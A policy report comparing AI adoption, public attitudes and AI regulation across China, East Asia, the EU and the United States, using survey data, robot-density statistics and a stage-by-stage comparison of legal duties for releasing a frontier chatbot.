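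If the goal refers to people who use generative AI, China is roughly on course for 2027. The share of the population using it has been rising by about seven percentage points every six months since mid-2025, and at that pace would reach about 71% at the end of 2027. The 2030 goal would be much harder to meet, since only 80.1% of the population used the internet in December 2025.

But many of these people use AI lightly. In December 2025 the average user spent 143 minutes a month (less than five minutes a day) in AI companies' own apps and about six minutes with phone makers' assistants. Students made up 30% of users and factory workers 1.3%, and only about one user in nine used AI to write or edit code. But work use is growing fast. People used AI office tools more than twice as often in mid-2026 as a year earlier, according to 王.

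The figures for industry look more impressive. CNNIC cites a survey by IDC, a market research company, in which the share of industrial firms using large models or agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. A rise this fast probably includes many trials. IDC may also have surveyed mainly larger companies, since nearly three quarters of China's small and medium-sized businesses are very small. Only 24% of industrial applications were in production itself, compared with 33% in research and design and 32% in management.

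Local governments have also taken up the initiative. Shenzhen uses AI "employees" for 240 kinds of task and reports that they have cut the time spent checking official documents by 90%. Eight ministries set separate goals for manufacturing for 2027, including 1,000 advanced industrial agents and 500 example applications for other firms to copy. Officials can meet goals like these by counting projects, even if factories produce no more than before.

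For AI to spread faster, ordinary firms also need computing services they can rent. CSIS considers China's low use of cloud computing an obstacle because it makes new software harder to spread and update. American firms already use cloud services widely, and the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than half of the world market. AI Plus has probably encouraged many Chinese firms to try AI, but nobody has yet shown that it has raised productivity across the economy.

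### Factory robots

China's lead is clearest in industrial robots. It installed about 295,000 in 2024, 54% of the world total, according to the IFR's *World Robotics 2025*. Japan installed 44,500, the United States 34,200 and South Korea 30,600. According to CSIS, China had 2,027,200 robots in operation that year and the United States had 393,700. China had about five times as many robots but also about four times as many people, so the difference per person is much smaller.

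Robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, adjusts for the size of each country's industry. In 2023 South Korea had 1,012, the most in the world, followed by Singapore with 770. China had 470, Germany 429, Japan 419 and the United States 295. The EU average was 219.

The Chinese figure depends heavily on how one counts workers. China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023, so a density of 470 implies about 37 million manufacturing employees. China's economic census for the same year counted more than 100 million, which would bring the density below 180, well under the American level. China has a very large number of robots, but many of its factories use few or none.

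Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, and many don't use the kind of AI that runs chatbots. They still matter for the spread of AI because a country with many robots also has engineers who can install and maintain them, and manufacturers can add cameras and learning software to machines they already own. In Ding's account, these engineers are themselves a source of strength. But robot numbers mainly show how far a country automated its factories before large language models existed.

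### Ageing and automation

Demography explains part of this pattern. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared countries' rates of ageing with the number of industrial robots they adopted between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing as the ratio of workers over 55 to those aged 21 to 55, who do most of the physical work in factories. When those younger workers become scarce, their wages rise and robots become a better investment.

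A rise of ten percentage points in the ratio of older to middle-aged workers was associated with an increase of about 0.9 robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with an average increase of about three over the period. Ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. Prosperous countries might both age faster and buy more robots, so Acemoglu and Restrepo also predicted ageing from birth rates decades earlier, which recent prosperity could not have affected, and still found the relationship. Within the United States, areas that aged faster also had more companies that install robots.

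South Korea, Japan and China all fit this explanation to some degree. South Korea had the world's lowest fertility rate in 2024, about 0.75 children per woman, and it has the highest robot density. China's working-age population has been shrinking for more than a decade. These countries would have strong reasons to automate even without rivals, so their robot purchases are weak evidence of a strategy to overtake the West.

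Age can't be the whole explanation, because Japan has an older population than South Korea but less than half its robot density. South Korea also has unusually large electronics and car industries, which buy more robots than any others.

An older population could mean more robots in factories but fewer people using chatbots, because older people use chatbots less. Based on CNNIC's figures, about 18% of Chinese internet users aged 60 or over had used generative AI by the end of 2025, compared with about 78% of those under 20. Japan fits this pattern, but South Korea is ageing even faster, and no country in Microsoft's data has had quicker growth in AI use since mid-2025.

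## Public attitudes and the cultural explanation

People in China and South Korea are much more likely than people in most Western countries to say in polls that they are excited about AI. Japan, the usual example of a culture at ease with robots, is one of the less enthusiastic countries. This doesn't fit the popular explanation that East Asian traditions make people welcome machines while Western traditions make people fear them. If that explanation is right, Western publics will probably stay wary for a long time, and East Asian states will find it easier to spread AI through their economies.

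### Excitement and concern

Each year the polling company Ipsos asks people whether products and services that use AI make them excited and, separately, whether they make them nervous. In its AI Monitor, Ipsos (2026) found that 83% of people in China were excited, 74% in South Korea and 61% in Singapore, but only 40% in New Zealand and 36% in Australia. About two thirds of Australians and New Zealanders were nervous. Japan's figures were low for both. In China, 77% expected wider use of AI to improve the economy, while more Australians expected harm than benefit.

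Pew asked a different question in 25 countries in the first half of 2025, surveying 28,333 adults outside the United States and 5,023 Americans (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew did not survey China.

The table shows ten of those countries. The last column comes from the 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, which also covered trust in government. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports the survey results.

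| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Trust their government to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 46% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 32% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 49% |
| Sweden | 31% | 45% | 22% | 46% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% | 42% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 39% |
| Canada | 45% | 45% | 9% | 40% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 46% |
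| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 50% |
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 31% |

South Korea and Israel were the only 2 of the 25 countries where more people were mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned. Japanese and German answers were almost identical. In the Ipsos survey, Americans trusted their government least and Singaporeans trusted theirs most, at 81%. Stanford HAI's chart of these answers leaves out China.

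The largest of these surveys is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. It asked employees whether they relied on AI's output when making decisions and were comfortable giving it the information it needed. Worldwide, 53% of employees trusted AI at work. The share was between 40% and 48% in most North American and European countries, and far higher in China, India and Nigeria. Employees in Japan and South Korea were among the least likely to report that their employer helped them learn about AI, so South Koreans' enthusiasm for AI probably doesn't come from their workplaces.

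### What distorts the comparison

Ipsos found 74% of South Koreans excited about AI, while Pew found 22% mainly excited. Both can be right, because someone who is excited and nervous would agree with Ipsos's separate statements about excitement and nervousness but belong in Pew's middle category, which 61% of South Koreans chose. The gap is wider in Indonesia, where 76% were excited in the Ipsos survey but only 14% were mainly excited in Pew's, not far above the American figure.

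Two surveys published within a week of each other in September 2026 also gave opposite impressions. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Pew, also surveying 37 countries, asked about jobs and found that more people expected AI to destroy them than to create them. But the two organisations broadly agreed about where people worry. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high levels of worry in Western countries, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries.

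People also differ in how they use rating scales. The psychologists Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) found that secondary-school students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than Americans and Canadians did, although this generally didn't change how the countries' averages compared. South Korea and Japan had the largest middle categories of the 25 countries in Pew's survey, which may reflect the same habit. When only people who took a side are counted, South Korea still stands out but Japan still doesn't. In that group, 58% of South Koreans were mainly excited, compared with 42% of Swedes, 37% of Germans, 36% of Japanese and 17% of Americans.

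People in some countries are more likely to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. This may be why so many Indians told Ipsos both that they were excited about AI (79%) and that they were nervous about it (63%). Subtracting one figure from the other removes much of the effect, because the habit raises both. Excitement still exceeds nervousness by 16 points in India, while it falls 31 points short in Australia, so the habit can't account for the difference between the two countries.

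Sampling is a bigger problem for China. For a separate survey with Google, Ipsos (2026) recruited people outside the United States from online panels and by "river" sampling, which recruits people as they browse websites. These methods miss anyone offline, about a fifth of China's population, and over-represent educated city dwellers. If online panels represented only 60% of Chinese adults, and the other 40% were no more excited than Australians, the national figure would fall from 83% to about 64%, which is still high. The differences between countries in the Melbourne survey remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education.

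Chinese respondents may also be careful about what they tell a stranger. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) compared direct questions with list experiments. In a list experiment, people report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half of them see a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages is the estimated share of people who agree with it. Support for the Communist Party was above 90% when the researchers asked directly, but between 50% and 70% when they used lists.

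Criticizing AI in China is less dangerous than criticizing the party, but praising a national priority is still the safer answer to a survey. Even so, about half of internet users in China agreed that AI might replace their jobs, much the same as in the United States, according to S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026). China's lead in enthusiasm over the English-speaking countries is therefore probably real, but smaller than in the Ipsos figures.

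### Divisions within the West and within Asia

The polling firm Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in nine countries in 2026. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35% across seven countries in continental Europe, according to Social Europe. Between 41% and 45% of Germans, French, Poles, Italians and Hungarians gave a neutral answer or didn't know. Social Europe suggests that Americans and Britons have experienced more of AI's downsides. For example, 63% of Americans thought a data centre next door would be bad news, at least twice the share in the European countries.

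Pew's results partly support this division. The French and Germans were less concerned than Americans and Britons, but Italians were as concerned as Americans. The strongest pessimism is mostly in English-speaking countries, which also share much of their media, so "the West" is too broad a label for it.

Attitudes also depend on what the AI is for. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan but not China. On average, about 60% worried that AI and other machines would take over many jobs within ten years, 57% would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, and about half would be if a robot operated on them. Americans were more worried than average about jobs (68%) but about average on surgery. The Japanese and South Koreans were more comfortable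 than most with the cars and the surgery. People in the Philippines were the most worried or uncomfortable on all three questions.

Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in these answers. The rest was between people in the same country, so nationality is a poor guide to what someone thinks of AI. National averages can still differ considerably. If differences between countries account for 6% of the variation on a question that averages 60%, the usual formula for such models would put most countries between 49% and 70%. The interviews also took place at different times between late 2022 and early 2026, when opinion in some countries was changing quickly.

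### Friendly robots and Frankenstein

The cultural explanation usually begins with religion. In Shinto, Japan's native tradition, spirits can inhabit rocks, trees and manufactured objects, and some schools of Buddhism hold that all things share in Buddha-nature. A person raised with these ideas may see no sharp line between a human and a machine. Japanese priests have held funerals for broken Aibos, Sony's robot dogs. Christianity teaches that only humans have souls and only God can create life, so making an artificial person seems like taking over God's role.

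Fiction follows the same pattern. Astro Boy, the hero of a Japanese comic that began in 1952, is a robot child who protects people, and Doraemon is a robot cat who helps a schoolboy. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the creature destroys its maker's family. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots kill nearly everyone.

This account fits Japan better than the countries that are keenest on AI. Shinto has little following in China or South Korea, and more than a quarter of South Koreans are Christian. Indonesia and Malaysia have Muslim majorities, yet 76% and 71% of respondents there told Ipsos they were excited about AI. It is also easy to choose examples from fiction selectively, since R2-D2 has been popular with Western audiences for half a century.

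Researchers have tested parts of the cultural explanation directly. Bartneck and colleagues (2007) gave a 14-question scale of negative attitudes towards robots to 467 people in seven countries, including Japan, China and the United States. They recruited about half at universities and half through online communities of Aibo enthusiasts. Americans had the most positive attitudes and Mexicans the most negative, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. The groups were small and unusual, so the ranking is weak evidence, but it is the opposite of what the cultural explanation predicts.

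MacDorman and colleagues (2009), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, tried to measure attitudes that people might not admit to. They gave staff at a Japanese and an American university a timed sorting test, in which people respond faster when two things they associate with each other share a key. Although the Japanese staff had much more experience of robots, both groups associated humans more strongly than robots with pleasant words, and robots more strongly than humans with weapons. The researchers concluded that something other than attitudes better explains why Japan has adopted so many robots.

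Later work is more favorable to the thesis. Yam and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier findings and proposed that history, religion and exposure to machines could all make Asians more accepting of them, but presented no new data to test these hypotheses. Ge and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, surveyed Chinese people and Americans about their ideal AI. Compared with European Americans, Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to feel connected with it. African Americans' answers resembled those of both groups, which is hard to fit into a division between East and West.

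The best evidence for a cultural effect comes from Folk and colleagues (2025), who ran two studies of attitudes to chatbots as companions, with 1,659 participants in total. In the first, students of East Asian heritage at a Canadian university expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than students of European heritage did, and were more comfortable with other people bonding with one. The students shared a government and an economy, so neither can easily explain the difference. The second study found a similar difference between adults in China and Japan and adults in the United States. In both studies, a stronger tendency to attribute human qualities to technology statistically accounted for much of the gap, as the religious version of the thesis would predict.

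Culture therefore seems to affect how people feel about machines as companions. It may also help explain why the Japanese and South Koreans are comfortable with driverless cars and robot surgeons. But someone can be happy to chat with a machine and still doubt that AI will improve the economy, and opinions about the economy are more relevant to national policy. A liking for machine companions also doesn't always show up in larger surveys. When Ipsos and Google asked about using AI for companionship, very few Japanese were extremely excited, and 18% didn't know what they thought, the highest share of any country.

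### Growth, experience, trust and jobs

Opinion has also changed too fast for old traditions to be the main cause. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and was still 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Between 2022 and 2025, the share of Germans who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose 12 percentage points, slightly more than in China. Culture could still affect where each country started.

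Recent growth better explains why poorer countries are enthusiastic about AI. Income per person in China has grown more than tenfold since 1990, so most Chinese adults have seen their lives improve as new technology arrived. Japan's has grown by only about a third. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* gives a bleak economic outlook as one of three likely reasons for Japanese attitudes. A poll reported by GZERO Media (2026) found that people in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic about AI. But growth explains little about the differences among rich countries. The American and Australian economies have grown much faster than Japan's, yet Americans and Australians are far more worried about AI than the Japanese. Poland's economy has grown faster than Germany's, and Poles are also more concerned than Germans.

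Another of the foundation's reasons is that few Japanese people use AI. About 40% of non-users thought they didn't need it in their lives, and a similar share didn't know how to use it. The foundation acknowledges that pessimism may also reduce use, since pessimists have less reason to try AI. Some 53% of Japanese had heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share in the 25 countries Pew surveyed, compared with 21% of South Koreans, so lack of awareness is not the problem. Bartneck and colleagues found that people who had interacted with an Aibo had better attitudes to robots, but that owning one made no difference. Americans use AI more than the Japanese do but like it less, so using AI doesn't reliably make people enthusiastic about it.

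The remaining reason the foundation gives is distrust of the government and companies that promote AI. This fits Singapore, where people have great confidence in their government, and the United States, where they have little. Poushter and colleagues also found that, within countries, people enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. Across the ten countries in the table, however, trust and concern are almost uncorrelated (about −0.1). Italians trust their government much more than the Japanese do but are nearly twice as likely to be mainly concerned about AI.

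Fear for jobs explains American pessimism about AI better than it explains the differences between countries. In Pew's 2026 survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, the third-highest share among the 37 countries, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). But people can evidently be excited about AI while fearing its effect on jobs. In South Korea, 74% were excited, yet only 14% told Ipsos that AI would improve the job market and 55% thought it would make it worse. S&P Global found that two thirds of South Korean internet users worried that AI might replace their own jobs, a larger share than in the United States.

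Japan's "pessimism" also depends partly on the survey. Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* (2020) reported that majorities in most of the Asian publics surveyed thought AI was good for society, including about two thirds of respondents in Japan. In newer surveys, Japanese respondents expect little from AI but aren't especially afraid of it. Such indifference may slow the spread of AI as much as fear would, though it creates less pressure for new laws.

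### What people want governments to do

Attitudes to AI are a poor guide to whether people want it regulated. Ipsos and Google asked which mattered more: advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI, or protecting industries through regulation. About 70% of South Koreans and 67% of Japanese chose advancing these fields, although only the South Koreans are notably excited about AI. So did 65% of the French and 63% of Germans, compared with 53% of Americans and Singaporeans. People might have answered differently if the alternative had been protection from dangerous AI rather than protection for industries.

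Support for regulation is higher on other survey questions. In a 2025 50-state survey of Americans, 41% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far. In Japan, nearly 70% favoured regulating AI development in a 2023 poll cited by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, yet the government chose a mainly voluntary law. South Korea has a binding law even though its public is the least concerned about AI of the 25 that Pew surveyed, while the United States has mainly voluntary federal rules even though Americans are among the most concerned. Comparing how countries regulate AI therefore requires comparing their laws, rather than inferring the differences from culture or public mood.

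## What each side's laws restrict

AI laws can restrict a model's training, its public release, its use in sensitive decisions such as hiring, and its output. A government can be strict about one of these and relaxed about another. China hardly restricts training but checks public chatbots before launch, while the EU lets companies launch them without permission but plans detailed requirements for software that screens job applicants. Some well-known laws are not yet fully in force.

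| Place | Main AI law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Bans, duties for general-purpose models and chatbot disclosure apply; high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| United States | No general federal law | Voluntary testing; consumer protection and other existing laws apply |
| California | SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 |
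| Illinois | SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| United Kingdom | No general law | Existing regulators apply existing laws |
| China | No general law; separate rules for generative AI, labelling and companions | In force |
| Japan | AI promotion act | In force since 2025; no penalties |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026; no fines for at least a year |
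| Taiwan | AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026; principles without penalties |

### Building models

None of these governments requires developers to ask permission before training a model. The EU's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, mostly apply once a company puts a model on the European market. The rules don't cover models still in research or prototyping, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

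The largest models are a partial exception. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law firm Steptoe explains. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at about 40% of their top speed would reach that total in roughly a month. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52*, an annotated copy of the rule. The developer may therefore have to report a model while still training it, but doesn't have to stop training.

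California and South Korea set their thresholds for frontier models ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in models they use only internally. This requirement is light, but few other laws cover unreleased models. Those models matter most under the frontier account of strategic advantage.

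China's generative AI rules cover only organisations that offer the technology to the mainland public, so a Chinese laboratory can train a model and use it for its own research without review under those rules. American export controls place the tightest legal limits on Chinese training. Japan is the most permissive about data. Since 2019, its copyright law has generally let developers copy works to train AI, unless this unreasonably harms the copyright owner.

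The EU and South Korean acts both exempt AI used only for defence or national security, so neither limits what armed forces can build.

### Releasing models to the public

China has the strictest release rule of the states compared here. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued rules on public generative AI services with six other regulators, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). A company must assess the safety of any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and file the results through the local cyberspace office. Officials interpret this category broadly enough to include ordinary public chatbots. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, notes that live products must prominently display the model's name and filing number.

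"Filing" works as an approval, though the word suggests a formality. Mercedes-Benz needed it for the assistant in an electric car, even though the assistant used a model from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister company. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* describes the product as having "passed the review of multiple national authorities". An app that only connects to a filed model needs a lighter registration, which local officials handle.

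A Chinese technical standard from 2024, TC260-003, shows what the tests involve. The company compiles at least 2,000 test questions on prohibited content, discrimination and other risks. It also needs a set of questions the model should refuse and another set it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a company can't pass by having its model refuse every sensitive question.

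Many models pass the review. By the regulator's count, companies had filed 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, as Cui (2025) reported in China Daily. The total reached 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 988 by June 2026, according to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*. The total grew by an average of about 20 a month in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 40 in the first half of 2026. The review therefore lets through far more than a few national champions, though these totals don't measure how long each company waited or how many gave up.

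The EU relies on documentation and later enforcement. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These risks include help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

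These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign it, arguing that it went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", ITPro reported. A company that refuses must still tell the Commission how it will comply by other means.

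California's SB 53 uses similar methods but requires less. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They have 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and the law protects employees who warn of dangers. New York will allow only 72 hours for incident reports and can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

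Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, much as the American government does. Canada, Australia and New Zealand have no general AI law. Canada's proposed act lapsed in January 2025, and in December of that year Australia dropped its plan for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI.

South Korea requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Fines are limited to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government is not yet imposing them. Taiwan's act leaves ministries to work out a system of risk categories. Singapore relies mostly on voluntary frameworks.

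### Washington against the states

American state AI laws may not survive. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money. California had the most to lose, because it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

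But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress has to override the law, or a court has to strike it down. Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). A court case over Colorado's AI law became the main test of the federal government's power to block state AI laws.

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a federal framework that would override state laws on AI development for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the framework would also write existing federal programmes into law. A state rule on how employers use AI might survive an override limited to AI development, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act probably would not. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes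 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Congress had not passed a general AI law by late October. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal move to override state laws since Trump's order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). If the federal government overrode state laws without imposing equivalent duties, the United States would have almost no binding safety rules specific to frontier models.

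### Hiring, credit and other sensitive uses

The AI Act is best known for its four tiers of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned practices in the top tier. They include social scoring, reading emotions in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The second tier covers high-risk uses such as marking exams, sorting job applications, scoring borrowers and assisting in surgery. The third, which includes chatbots and deepfakes, requires disclosure. Most other AI systems, such as spam filters, fall in the fourth tier, which adds no duties of its own.

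Companies that supply high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system meets the rules before selling it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

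The official reason was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had finished only one standard by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, acknowledges that the delays made compliance "heavier than expected".

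The Omnibus also weakened some rules permanently. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Other rules became stricter. On 2 December 2026, a ban took effect on AI systems that produce images of child sexual abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers selling and using such systems, but not developing the underlying ability to make images.

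Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic, and that the EU delayed the rules without fixing their excessive demands on high-risk systems. This is largely right about hiring and credit, where the main duties remain. But the delay can have lasting effects, because most systems already on the market when the rules begin will be exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling that version for years without complying, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

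South Korea's AI Basic Act covers "high-impact" uses such as hiring, lending, health care and nuclear power. It requires suppliers to manage risks, provide human oversight and explain results as far as they can. At the end of 2026, South Korea's general duties for sensitive uses are in force, while the EU's are still pending. The Korean duties are lighter, though, and companies that ignore them don't yet face fines.

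Chinese regulators added ethics reviews in March 2026. Organisations whose AI work may raise ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and outside experts review some projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. Japan and Britain place no special AI duties on employers or banks, though their privacy and discrimination laws still apply.

### What an AI system may say

China restricts the content of AI answers far more than any Western state does. Providers must keep output consistent with "socialist core values" and prevent content that undermines state power, national unity or social stability. They must also avoid discrimination and false information, according to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. Regulators can shut down public services that skip the filing process, and prosecutors can bring criminal cases. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that Chinese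 authorities are prosecuting the founder of Alien Chat over pornographic content the service generated.

Some of China's AI rules protect users and others protect the Communist Party's hold on power, and both kinds delay or block some products. A measure of caution that counts only safety rules would miss much of what Chinese developers have to do. But political censorship doesn't reduce the risk of an AI system escaping control, so it shouldn't count as evidence that China takes that risk seriously.

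Since September 2025, Chinese providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and hidden marks in the files. Regulators have taken action against companies that left out either, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). The EU began applying similar requirements in August 2026 but gave providers already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. South Korea also requires labels, including clear ones on realistic deepfakes.

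China's newest AI rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover companion chatbots, which imitate a human personality to offer continuing emotional support. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out providers' duties. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and must get a parent's consent before offering other companion services to children under 14. If a user shows signs of addiction, the provider must issue a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems at risk of suicide, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

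Companies must send a safety assessment to provincial regulators before launching an AI companion, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. App stores must check that companies have done this. Ordinary question-answering, customer service, work assistants and education are exempt. Fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service.

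California passed its own law on AI companions in 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors to take a break at least every three hours, but it does not require a review before launch. The First Amendment makes broad Chinese-style content rules nearly impossible in the United States. Federal law does, however, require online platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted.

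### Voters, schools and consumer protection

Some of the strongest restrictions on AI in the United States have come from outside AI law. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota (Capital B, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

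Opponents mostly objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution, so the results don't show how people would vote on AI safety. A company can move a project to another town, but such a vote can still restrict compute more directly than SB 53, which doesn't limit how many chips anyone can use.

The two largest school districts in the United States have also moved to restrict students' use of AI. In September 2026 New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

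The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has investigated leading developers. In October it confirmed that it had sent legal demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported that Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models. The FTC needed no new AI law because it can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, so an American government that opposes AI regulation can still restrain AI companies.

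East Asian governments also use older powers. China's education ministry told schools in 2025 not to let primary pupils use open-ended AI text generators on their own. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to early 2022, largely because of their electricity use. Privacy regulators on both sides have restricted chatbots. Italy made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks in 2023, and South Korea halted new downloads of DeepSeek's app for about two months in 2025.

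### One chatbot in four places

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a chatbot using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to offer it to the public in December 2026. The chatbot writes text and makes images. The company expects millions of users and markets it as a general assistant, not as a companion or a hiring tool.

| Stage | European Union | California | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
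| Training | Notify the Commission when it becomes clear that training will pass 10²⁵ operations | No notice or permission needed | Use lawfully obtained data; no permission needed | No duty specific to AI |
| Before release | Write technical documentation, publish a summary of training content, evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework, a report on the model and a summary of the training data | Assess safety, file the results and wait for clearance | Nothing mandatory; official guidelines recommend checking for risks |
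| At release | Tell users they are talking to AI and mark its output | Put hidden marks in images and offer a free tool to detect them | Show the filing number, verify users' identities, label output and filter banned content | Nothing mandatory |
| After release | Report serious incidents and give officials information or access on request | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Remove illegal content, correct the model and handle complaints | Make an effort to cooperate with the government |
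| Main sanction | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | Suspension of the service | Official guidance, with no fine |

The EU requires the longest list of safety tasks and could fine this company up to $60 million. But the company can prepare most of the documents while it finishes the model, and then choose when to release it. In China, it has to wait for officials to approve the release, and they could refuse.

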